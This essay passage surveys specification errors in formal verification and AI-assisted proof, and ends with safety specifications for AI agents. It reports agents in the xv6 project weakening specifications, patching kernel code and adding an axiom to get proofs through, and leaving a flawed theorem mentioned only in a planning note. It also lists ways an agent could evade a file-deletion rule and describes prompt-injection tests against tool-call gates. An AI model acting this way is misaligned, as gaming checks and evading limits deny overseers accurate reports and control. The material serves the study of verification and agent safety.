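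This resembles the airline staff's trouble with the word "flight", except that linearizability is a technical term and everyone involved was an expert. Even with a formal definition, somebody has to decide which events in the real system count as requests.

The specification matched what its authors wanted but not what many users would expect, so whether the gap was a specification error depends on which group's wishes count. The researchers argue that applications generally rely on exactly-once execution, and that different readings of the term are enough to cause bugs in them. That seems right, and a comment in the code helps only the users who read it.

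MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the same research, gives an example from FSCQ, a verified file system. Programs call the function "fdatasync" to make sure a file's data is on disk. FSCQ's formal specification of this function didn't match what some users expected the function to do.

FSCQ's specification also left open which error code a program should receive when something goes wrong. This makes the specification shorter, but it is harmless only if no program depends on which code it receives.

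### A check that is always true

The specification error in Chapar is harder to defend. Its developers proved that the store keeps its promise of causal consistency, and they also used a model checker to test small client programs that run on the store. In one of these programs, the first client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The test came to roughly this:

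```
client 0:
    photo ← "NewPhoto"
    post ← "Uploaded"

client 1:
    if post = "Uploaded":
        if post = "":
            report a violation
```

The last condition should have been about the photo. As written, it can never hold, because the program reaches it only when the post is marked "Uploaded". The model checker would have found no violation even if the store had lost the photo. The developers accepted a one-line fix that replaced "post" with "photo".

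Such errors are easy to miss because a check that can't fail gives the same result as a working check that passes, so nobody has a reason to investigate. In this case the damage was small, since the store had its own proof and the faulty check affected only one example.

The same thing can happen to a whole theorem. If the specification and the environment assumptions contradict each other, every statement follows from them, including the requirement and its negation. If a team accidentally writes two incompatible assumptions, its theorem will be easier to prove than expected.

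### A false assumption about the environment

Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simple network protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. But the algorithms that the developers verified assume a reliable network. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which a duplicated packet breaks causal consistency:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key" and then replaces it with "Request".
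2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name.
3. The network delivers A's first update to client C's server for a second time, and the server applies it again.
4. Client C reads "Reply", but then looks up "key" and gets "NA".

Client C can see the answer but not the question. Before applying an update, the server checked that it had received all the preceding updates. An old update passes this check, so the server let it overwrite a newer one.

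A lost packet also caused harm, because the server never received that update and could hold back later updates that depended on it. The developers replied that Chapar guarantees causal consistency as long as the network has the properties the proof assumes. That is true, just as the Warsaw plane's software would have worked if the wheels had turned.

Some false assumptions concern things that programmers rarely think of as part of the environment, such as available memory. One of Verdi's servers could crash while helping another that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash happened in code generated automatically from the verified version. The proof was about a function that calls itself once for each missing request, and it assumed that the computer had enough memory for all those calls, but the real server ran out.

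A proof about a design can also depend on assumptions about the code. Raft has a formal specification in TLA+ and a machine-checked proof of correctness. Hundreds of groups have implemented it. In 2026, Lim, Primi and Padhye of Antithesis, a company that tests distributed systems, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested. They described three bugs in HashiCorp Raft, which many companies use in production.

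The most serious error broke an assumption that each machine handles one message at a time. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term should have at most one leader. HashiCorp's code handled most messages in a single queue, but it processed certain short "heartbeat" messages separately, probably to save time. Suppose machine A is the leader for term 5 and hasn't yet been notified that B has become the leader for term 6. While A is recording a client's command, a heartbeat from B arrives and changes A's term number to 6. A then labels the command with term 6, although A was never the leader for that term.

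B may have recorded a different command in the same position, also for term 6. Raft treats two entries as identical if their position and term match, so the machines don't detect the conflict. They end up with different data, which Raft is supposed to prevent.

The programmers caused this bug by departing from Raft's specification, so it wasn't an error in the specification. In another of the three bugs, the code didn't follow a written rule about discarding old records. The TLA+ specification leaves out the part of Raft that contains this rule, and it also leaves out replacing machines and handling corrupted packets. So a proof that the code refines the TLA+ specification could have caught the first bug but would have missed the second.

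### A boundary drawn too narrowly

Every proof covers only part of a system, and the rest can still contain errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report such errors in CompCert, the verified C compiler. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers and compared the output of the compiled programs. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

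CompCert's first wrong result came from a function that returns the value of

−1 <= (1 && x)

In C, the part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0, because CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large positive number. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which translates the source code into the form where the proof begins. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

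Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor has only 16 bits for that number, so it can't go below −32,768. The description omitted this limit because the developers assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject them, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

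Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimisations, but found some in those of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and the version then in development was the only compiler for which Csmith could find no wrong results. That is strong evidence that the proof was worth having. But Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the tests provide little evidence about those features.

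CompCert's developers knew which parts they had left unverified, but researchers thought they had covered the important parts of WPA2, the system that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and that the encryption protocol was secure. In over a decade, nobody had found an attack on the exchange other than guessing passwords, until Vanhoef found one that affected almost every device with Wi-Fi.

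The device encrypts its data with the key and a counter, called a nonce, which must never repeat a value under the same key. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key, sets the nonce to 0, and confirms this with the fourth message. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point assumes the third was lost and sends it again. The device then installs the same key again and resets the nonce to 0, so an attacker can make it repeat nonce values just by blocking the fourth message.

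To see why this is harmful, let K be the string of bits that the device computes from the key and a particular nonce. The device encrypts a message P₁ by combining it with K bit by bit, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If it later uses the same key and nonce for a message P₂, the attacker sees

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K  
C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K

and can combine them to remove K:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

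An attacker who knows or can guess P₁ can therefore work out P₂, without ever learning the key.

The attack doesn't contradict either proof. The key stays secret, as the first proof showed, and the encryption is secure as long as no nonce repeats. Each specification was reasonable on its own, but together they left out a step. The formal models of the exchange didn't include the moment when the device installs the key, so nobody had proved that this happens only once.

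A remark in the standard made things worse for some devices, because it seems to suggest clearing the key from memory after installing it. Software on Android 6.0 and later did this, so when the third message arrived again, it installed an all-zero key.

Repairing the standard was also difficult. Vanhoef and a colleague, Piessens, proposed countermeasures and argued informally that these would work. The standards body adopted slightly different ones. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new attacks that got around both sets.

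Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first formal model detailed enough to show these attacks. They included the encryption and features seemingly unrelated to security, such as a power-saving mode. Such models usually assume perfect cryptography, but theirs lets an attacker exploit a repeated nonce. Without countermeasures, the model allows the attacks. They proved that with some of the later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and an attacker can't impersonate either side during the exchange.

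The original proofs of the WPA2 exchange, from 2005, have been described as "proof sketches". More careful proofs of the same statements wouldn't have helped, since the statements were true. A larger model was needed, and it took 15 years to arrive. The WPA2 standard has more than 3,000 pages, and it is hard to know in advance which of them matter.

### Breaking the code on purpose

One way to look for such errors is to break the code deliberately and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes random changes to a function, such as altering part of a condition, preventing an update or removing a statement, and then runs the verifier. If the broken program still passes, the specification may be incomplete.

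On three functions in IronFleet, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 tries to produce a version without duplicate detection that still passed. The search can be slow partly because IronFleet describes the protocol and the implementation separately, so the tool has to make matching changes to both. If the two don't match, the proof fails for that reason alone.

These figures probably overstate how quickly the tool would find an unknown error, because the researchers already knew about the missing property and chose the functions accordingly. The tool also can't determine whether a surviving change matters. For example, a sorting program that is no longer stable still satisfies the usual specification, and only its users can say whether the specification should require stability.

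The method works only when the code does something that the specification doesn't require. If the programmers also forgot the property, there is nothing to remove. The method would not have found the flaw in WPA2, because the devices followed the standard and the standard was faulty.

### Proving consequences of the specification

People can also test a specification by trying to prove things that should follow from it, or things that shouldn't. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronRSL's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the counter could have any value after a single operation. This confirmed that the property was missing, without any change to the code.

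Verifiers can also find specification errors by verifying an application that relies on the system. Someone who tried to prove that a bank's software works correctly on top of IronRSL would get stuck as soon as the proof needed exactly-once execution. The seL4 team ran into a similar problem when trying to prove that the kernel doesn't leak information. Their first refinement proof had already led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification.

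But the application needs a specification too, and that one may also contain errors. Each added layer moves the problem to a higher-level statement, ideally one that is simpler and closer to what people care about. People also have to think of the consequences they want to prove. For WPA2, the right consequence to prove would have been "the device never uses the same nonce twice with one key", but that can't be stated in a model without nonces. Contradictory assumptions would make every desirable consequence provable, but a team can rule them out by showing that at least one system satisfies both the specification and its assumptions.

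### Running the specification against the code

Testing is useful even when there is a proof, because it can show whether the proof's assumptions hold on a real machine. Fonseca and colleagues tested the joining code by itself, with a tool that reorders and duplicates packets, interrupts writes to disk and makes requests to the operating system fail. Their tests detected every bug in that code except one, in which Verdi ran out of memory. They didn't need to test the verified parts, so the job was fairly small.

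The specification can also serve as the standard for the tests, as it does for Cedar. MIT recommends a similar approach for file systems and mentions SibylFS, a formal specification that people can run against real file systems to see where the two differ.

When the specification and the code give different results, the specification may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or users may not mind either result. Agreement doesn't prove that both are correct, because the tests cover only some inputs and the specification and the code may share a mistake, as Dubray's payment software and its emulator did. Comparing single results also can't establish a property such as secrecy, which depends on what an attacker could learn from many different runs.

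### Independent review

Another option is to ask people who didn't write the specification to look for mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that such people also write the tests for it. Their own study was a review of this kind, and it found things the developers had missed or hadn't thought worth mentioning. They admit they didn't notice at first that IronFleet's specification lacked exactly-once execution.

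Luck also plays a part in finding these errors. Vanhoef found the WPA2 attack while rereading Wi-Fi code he had already read many times, to check some claims for another paper. He noticed the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program ran it twice, which other experts could have asked at any point in the previous decade.

Reviewers are good at noticing when a specification doesn't match their expectations, but they can't notice a problem if they share the authors' assumptions. They may also read a word like "linearizability" and assume it has the meaning they would give it. Longer specifications are harder to review, which is another reason for teams to keep them short.

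### Why these counts give no error rate

In Fonseca and colleagues' table, one verification bug in eight is in the specification, but this proportion can't be generalized. The researchers looked hardest at particular parts of three prototypes, and they point out that they can't know how many bugs they missed. The number of specification errors also falls from two to one if one accepts the IronFleet developers' view of linearizability.

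Specification errors are also harder to find than most other bugs. People notice when a server crashes, but a missing property has no effect until someone writes code that violates it. Neither of the two specification errors had made a server return a wrong result. Lutz's figures have the opposite bias, since they include only errors that testing had revealed.

There is a standard way to estimate how many errors remain. Two groups search independently, and if they find n₁ and n₂ errors with m in common, the total is roughly

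N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one group finds 10 errors and the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, there are probably about 20 in total, of which 14 have been found and about 6 remain. Fonseca and colleagues worked as a single group, so their study has no overlap to measure. Even with two groups, the estimate would probably be too low for specifications, because it assumes that the groups' searches are unrelated. Two groups of experts who were taught the same model of a Wi-Fi network would both have overlooked the key installation.

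## What changes when AI writes the code and the proofs

Most of the teams described so far wrote their proofs by hand, which took far longer than writing the specifications. AI agents can now do much of the proof writing. As people spend less time on proofs, specification becomes a larger share of their work, even if it takes no more hours than before.

seL4's figures show how large the change could be. The team spent about 4 person-months on the first abstract specification, 26 on the prototype and the C code, and 132 on the two refinement proofs. (This leaves out the general tools and libraries, which other projects can reuse.) The specification's share of the work was

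4 / (4 + 26 + 132) ≈ 2.5%

If the proofs cost nothing, it rises to

4 / (4 + 26) ≈ 13%

and if the code costs nothing either, specification is all that remains. The total falls from 162 person-months to 30, and then to 4. As in Brooks's calculation, the part that doesn't get cheaper limits the gain, so AI could make this project at most about 40 times faster without also helping with the specification.

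That limit is probably too high, because the 4 person-months covered only a first draft of the specification. Removing open choices from it later took another 18.5 person-months. Adding that time to both the specification effort and the total lowers the limit to about eight, although some of it went into repairing proofs, which agents could do. Agents would also find many of the faults that led to the 300 changes in the abstract specification, but somebody would still have to decide what the kernel should do instead.

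### How much agents can prove

Some proofs are already nearly free. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean. It relies on a table of states in which, for any symbol in use and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states must lead to it. Several language models proved this and three other properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

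Models did much worse in an experiment that Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues report in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. The experiment used Verina, a set of 189 small programming tasks with formal specifications in Lean. A model wrote each program, and if the program passed the tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and then 50 to prove it wrong.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
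|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and proved correct | 29 | 35 |
| Passed the tests, but no proof either way | 113 | 101 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 |
| Never got past Lean's type checker | 37 | 45 |

The models proved only about a fifth to a quarter of the programs that passed the tests. The others may well be correct, since the models didn't prove any of them wrong. The researchers also limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which is very little for a proof.

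Agents that can work for longer and use Lean's tools have since done far better. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three of them on CLEVER, a similar set of 161 tasks. The best agent wrote a program and proved it correct on 92.3% of the tasks where CLEVER's specification was sound. In *Vero* (2026), which uses whole repositories instead of single functions, GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent, without human help, reproved all of Iris, a demanding library for reasoning about concurrent programs.

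Proofs about the designs of real systems are still difficult. *TLAPS-Bench* (November 2026) has 70 proof tasks from 12 such designs, written in TLA+. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 31. Its success depended heavily on which invariants it chose and how it divided them up.

### Using an old program as the specification

In all of these tests, somebody had already written the specifications. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* avoids most of that work by generating them. The task was to translate the 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook, from the proof checker Rocq into Lean, and to prove each translation equivalent to the original. AI models did this for 1,237 statements, or 97%, without human help. The remaining 39 included six very hard statements that were holding up the others. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then did the rest. Theorem Labs estimates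 that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

Nobody wrote 1,276 specifications, because a program produced each one from the original text. But people had to define "equivalent" once, and the obvious definition was wrong. Two data types count as equivalent if there are functions between them, *to* and *from*, such that

from(to(x)) = x and to(from(y)) = y

for every x and y. If one applies the same rule to statements, any two true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct" whenever the compiler is correct. Theorem Labs therefore also requires the parts of a statement to match the parts of its translation.

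This approach suits any change that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as making it faster or moving it to another language. It doesn't help with new behaviour, and a translated program keeps any mistakes in the original.

### What the lean-zip proofs cover

lean-zip shows what agents can do with a real library and little guidance. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had Claude rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 sessions. The main theorem is that for any data smaller than a gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at every compression level,

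decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this, provided the decompressor did the same. So would a pair of functions that used a format no other program could read. Users didn't ask for the size limit either. Claude chose it because it made the proof work.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude also proved the same result for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib and gzip both use. Those theorems have the same gap. The best evidence that lean-zip compresses data in the right format is that it passed zlib's existing tests.

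Proving that the decompressor follows the published format on every valid file would rule out a private format. Specifying that the compressor should make files smaller is harder. No compressor can shorten every file losslessly, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Users want it to shorten the files they have, and it isn't obvious how to define those.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of strange inputs. The blogger used a Claude agent, and removed the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and found two bugs.

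One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. That code used the size stated in a file's header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but it calculated this sum modulo 2⁶⁴. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result was 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more than that into them, which could overwrite other data. Another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Both ZIP files would have been harmless if lean-zip's archive reader had been required to check the stated size against the real file.

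The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but Lean prevents most such errors in any program, even one with no theorems about what it computes. Fuzzing for crashes also doesn't reveal much about whether a program's answers are right.

The proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. An independently written checker accepted it too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the kernel had failed to check one kind of expression properly, and that Lean's developers had a fix ready the day after they received the bug report.

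### Whether specification stays with people

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. He thinks agents will probably be able to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years, and the challenge will then be defining the specification correctly. He regards this as progress because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand".

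That was certainly true of seL4. But the comparison matters less once nobody writes proofs by hand. A company will instead compare the cost of a specification with the cost of going without one. An AI agent can write an unverified program from a few sentences of English, so many companies may decide a specification isn't worth the trouble, even if the proof is free.

De Moura, who created Lean, also expects verification to spread, starting with cryptography, compression, databases and compilers. He argues that a specification is easier to write than an optimised program, and that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification. Amazon did much the same with Cedar. This partly answers Gonzalez's claim that a precise specification turns into code, since that code may be much simpler than the optimised program. But it doesn't help with the systems Dodds has in mind, such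 as a PDF reader, for which nobody has written an obviously correct program, even a slow one.

Researchers who use agents for this work mostly agree that people remain responsible for the specification, though their part may be small. In *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026), the human expert describes the problem in ordinary language, reviews the specifications that agents write, and occasionally supplies an important invariant. Three experts finished in two weeks what Ioannidis and colleagues estimate would have taken about half a year by hand. That is about four times faster if the estimate is for one person, or about 13 times faster if it is for all three.

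Theorem Labs claims a 350-fold gain for lf-lean, where nobody had to review separate specifications. The comparison is weak evidence because the tasks were very different and both teams estimated their own savings, but it fits the idea that the specification limits the gain.

Reviewing can also be a lot of work. Swamy (2026), in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, had agents verify about 50 algorithms from a standard textbook without writing any specification, code or proof himself. The agents produced the first 10,000 lines very quickly, but it took another month of reviews and revisions to reach a version he was willing to publish. That version had more than 100,000 lines, including roughly 5,000 lines of specification that people still needed to check. He calls this checking perhaps the most important open problem in the field.

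### A kernel that agents verified

The best comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6's 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days with many Claude Code agents. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, nearly ten times as many as the two seL4 refinement proofs. It starts from the compiled machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

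The main theorem describes what a user sees on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers other commands, including ones that read a file after the machine restarts. But a machine that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to check that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

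Changing specifications was the slowest part of the project. Most of these specifications described a single function or layer of the kernel. When the researchers tried to prove the "echo" theorem, these turned out to be too weak, and the researchers had to revise them repeatedly, which took about an hour each time. Readers of the final theorem don't have to trust these intermediate specifications, because Rocq checks that the theorem follows from the code. The intermediate specifications are part of the proof, which agents were supposed to make easier.

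The agents were good at proving individual functions correct but bad at choosing what to specify about them. For the file system, they kept describing individual bytes on the disk, which made the specifications long and fragile. The researchers had to make them describe files and directories instead. The instructions the researchers wrote for the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

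Agents also sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and told the agents which files not to change. In another case, a bug in the kernel kept an agent from completing a proof. The agent didn't notice the bug, and it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around the problem.

A theorem meant to show that files survive a power failure was worse. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't cover files that users had saved. An agent had recorded this problem in a long planning document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether all the unfinished work was done, expecting a yes.

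### Whether AI can write the specification

If agents could write specifications that match what people want, much of the remaining work would disappear too. Several studies in 2026 measured how often agents do this, and their results differed widely.

*Verus-SpecGym* asked models to write formal specifications for 581 programming contest problems. To check each specification, the researchers turned it into a program and ran it on the contest's official tests and on inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. Some specifications accepted wrong answers and others rejected right ones. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program.

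*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 164 simpler problems, yet the best score was only 28%. But a specification passed only if a model could prove in Rocq that it accepted all the correct outputs. The best model could complete these proofs for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written for the same problems. So the low score probably has more to do with hard proofs than with bad specifications.

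Sosso and colleagues found that specifications written by experts can be wrong. The CLEVER benchmark compares a model's specification with one written by a person, and accepts the model's version only if somebody can prove the two equivalent. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 59 of the 161 tasks at its first attempt. When the researchers examined the failures, they found errors in 80 of the 161 human specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Over several attempts, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 98.8% of the tasks.

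An error rate of about one half is surprisingly high for specifications of short functions that people had written carefully enough to publish as a standard. It suggests that the best agents already write small specifications at least as well as many experts. But the 98.8% figure is less certain than the count of human errors, because it relies on the agents' own judgement, which the researchers then inspected. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

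Thirteen other CLEVER tasks had descriptions that people could reasonably read in more than one way. Claude tried every task a second time with more guidance and failed on 105. The researchers then asked it for all the acceptable readings of those 105 tasks. It wrote 290 specifications, of which only 15 were provably equivalent to the human version. Many of those human versions were wrong, but on the 80 tasks where the human version was sound, the extra readings raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65.

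Agents make more serious mistakes on larger programs. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, checked the specifications of 52 textbook algorithms that Swamy's agents had verified and found gaps in 8. One was for a fixed-size hash table, where adding an item can fail if the table is full. The specification left out that condition, so a table that rejected every item would have satisfied it.

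Another gap was in the agents' specification for Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. For three points joined by links of weight 1, 2 and 3, the answer is the first two links, with a total weight of 3. The specification covered little more than the sizes of the lists in the result, so it allowed wrong answers. An earlier AI review had listed the program as proved to return links that connect every point. Agents later fixed these gaps, with several rounds of criticism from Swamy and Lahiri.

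A faulty program can also lead a model to write a faulty specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models written requirements, each with a C program that might not meet it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. Verification should have failed for these, but it sometimes succeeded because the model wrote a specification that was too weak to reveal the bug or that described what the faulty program did. Better prompts didn't fully solve the problem. This is a serious risk when the same agent writes the program, the specification and the proof.

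Nearly all of these studies start from a clear written description of a small task, so they measure how well models translate a description into formal language. Finding out what somebody wants is a separate job. Even if the model that drafted the refund rule for Dubray's restaurant had formally specified that rule perfectly, every employee would still have been able to issue refunds.

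## Writing a safety specification for a general-purpose agent

The rule missing from Dubray's software covered one action by one program in one restaurant. A general-purpose agent can write code, send messages and place orders for almost anyone, so a rule for it has to cover situations that nobody has listed. The most direct proposal for writing such a rule formally is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). They argue that testing can't rule out rare failures or ones that a system hides during tests, and that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety.

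### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee needs three components. The world model takes an output of the AI system, such as an instruction to a power station, and returns its possible effects. The safety specification sorts those effects into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The verifier takes the world model, the specification, and the AI system or one of its outputs, and returns either a proof that no unacceptable effect will occur or an upper limit on the probability of one.

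Let a be an action, let W(a) be the set of probability distributions that the world model allows for its results, and let H be the set of outcomes that the specification forbids. A typical guarantee is then:

P(H) ≤ ε for every P in W(a)

W(a) can contain several distributions because people may not know which one is right. For example, the model can include both the case where an operator responds to an alarm and the case where they don't, without having to predict which will happen. The verifier then has to show that the limit holds in both cases.

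This has the same form as Jackson's argument about requirements. The world model corresponds to E, the assertions about the environment, and the AI system's behaviour corresponds to S. The safety specification is closest to R, the condition that people want to hold in the world. It is therefore more ambitious than seL4's specification, which describes only what happens at the kernel's boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of specification because a statement about inputs and outputs alone can't establish whether anybody gets hurt.

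The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ

With δ = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An agent that takes 1,000 steps would need a δ of about 0.00001 to reach 99%.

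The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Supporters call this arrangement a gatekeeper. Proving things about a large language model's internals doesn't look practical, and this arrangement avoids the need to do so.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

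| Level | Where the specification comes from |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is none |
| 1 | A pool of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | People write it in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it |
| 3 | People write formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | People write the top level in logic, and neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
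| 5 | AI systems write it in parts, and people audit every part |
| 6 | People write formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties, with substantial effort |
| 7 | It completely encodes everything that people might want, in every context |

Level 2 includes the written principles that some companies give their chatbots. Level 3 includes memory safety and most of the other partial specifications that people have verified. Nobody has produced anything like Level 7.

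Level 4 is attractive because it avoids defining the hardest terms. A robot's specification might forbid it to move its arm while a person is within two metres, and leave a neural network to recognise people. The formal rule is very short, but the network becomes part of the trusted base. If it fails to recognise someone in a wheelchair, the robot can injure them without violating the rule, because the rule covers only people the network recognises. Level 5 keeps every part readable, but there is a lot to read, as there was with the textbook algorithms that Swamy's agents verified.

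At every level, Dalrymple and colleagues exclude goals without an upper limit. "Earn at least £1 million" could be part of a safety specification, but "earn as much as possible" could not. They want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no incentive to go further.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build such a system is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple launched it, and the original 2024 plan was to let AI manage things like energy grids and clinical trials behind a gatekeeper. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised May 2026 thesis, that the plan was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

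The programme has since changed a great deal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme stopped selecting a team for its £18 million machine-learning strand. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme then dropped a planned second round of "cyber-physical" projects, in which software controls physical equipment, and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

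By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A £20 million call in ARIA's *funding opportunities* offers three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams must state their assumptions and the attacks they are defending against, and a separate team then tries to break what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

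Researchers in the theory strand are still developing the languages in which people would write world models and specifications. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the strand's intended output as a single dissertation-length document defining these languages. Some of the theory projects have closed, while others continue.

Cybersecurity has some of the best-understood specifications in computing, so the new plan is more likely to succeed but is a weaker test of whether people can specify safety in the wider world. ARIA says it changed the plan because AI advanced faster than expected and dangerous models may become openly available, which makes secure software more urgent. It doesn't cite the difficulty of specification as a reason. But one of the earlier projects, on drug supply chains, shows how much work comes before the formal part. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry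 while building its mathematical models.

### An agent that must never delete files outside one folder

Some safety rules for agents are easy to write. Suppose a user wants an agent to tidy up one folder, F, and never to delete a file anywhere else. An obvious start is a rule about commands:

if the agent runs delete(x), then x is in F

The agent can get around this by moving a file into F and deleting it there. A rule about results is safer. Let content(x, t) be the content of the file x after the agent's t-th action, or "none" if there is no such file. Then require, for every file x outside F and every t:

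if content(x, t) ≠ none, then content(x, t + 1) ≠ none

Moving a file into F now breaks the rule, because the file disappears from its old location. But the agent can still replace a file's contents with a blank page. To prevent that too, the rule can require that nothing outside F changes at all:

content(x, t + 1) = content(x, t)

This version is simpler than the previous one but stricter than the user's request, because it forbids the agent to edit a shared document or save a new file elsewhere. If the user doesn't need the agent to do either, it may be a sufficient specification in Wayne's sense.

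Even this version leaves a lot out:

- A shortcut inside F can lead to a file outside it, so "outside F" has to refer to where a file really is, whatever name the agent uses for it.
- The agent can save a script in F that another program runs at midnight. None of the agent's own actions then changes anything outside F.
- The agent can email a colleague and ask them to delete the file.
- Other programs change files while the agent is working, and the formula blames the agent for their changes.
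- The agent can delete everything inside F, or do nothing at all.

An operating system can block several of these. If the agent's account has no permission to write outside F, and every program it starts has the same limits, the agent can't use a shortcut or most scripts to write there. This is close to the integrity property that the seL4 team proved for their kernel. Emailing a colleague would still work, because no rule about files covers what people do after reading a message.

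*NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar gate for other actions, built by a program that turns written policies into fixed checks on an agent's tool calls, the requests it makes to other software. In banking tests, attackers tried to trick agents into following malicious instructions. Without the checks, the attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against one language model and 44.1% against another. With the checks, the agents still attempted the attacker's request in 42.4% and 40.7% of cases, but the gate blocked every attempt. The protection therefore worked even when the model misbehaved, though it depended on the policy covering the attack and on other software giving the gate accurate information.

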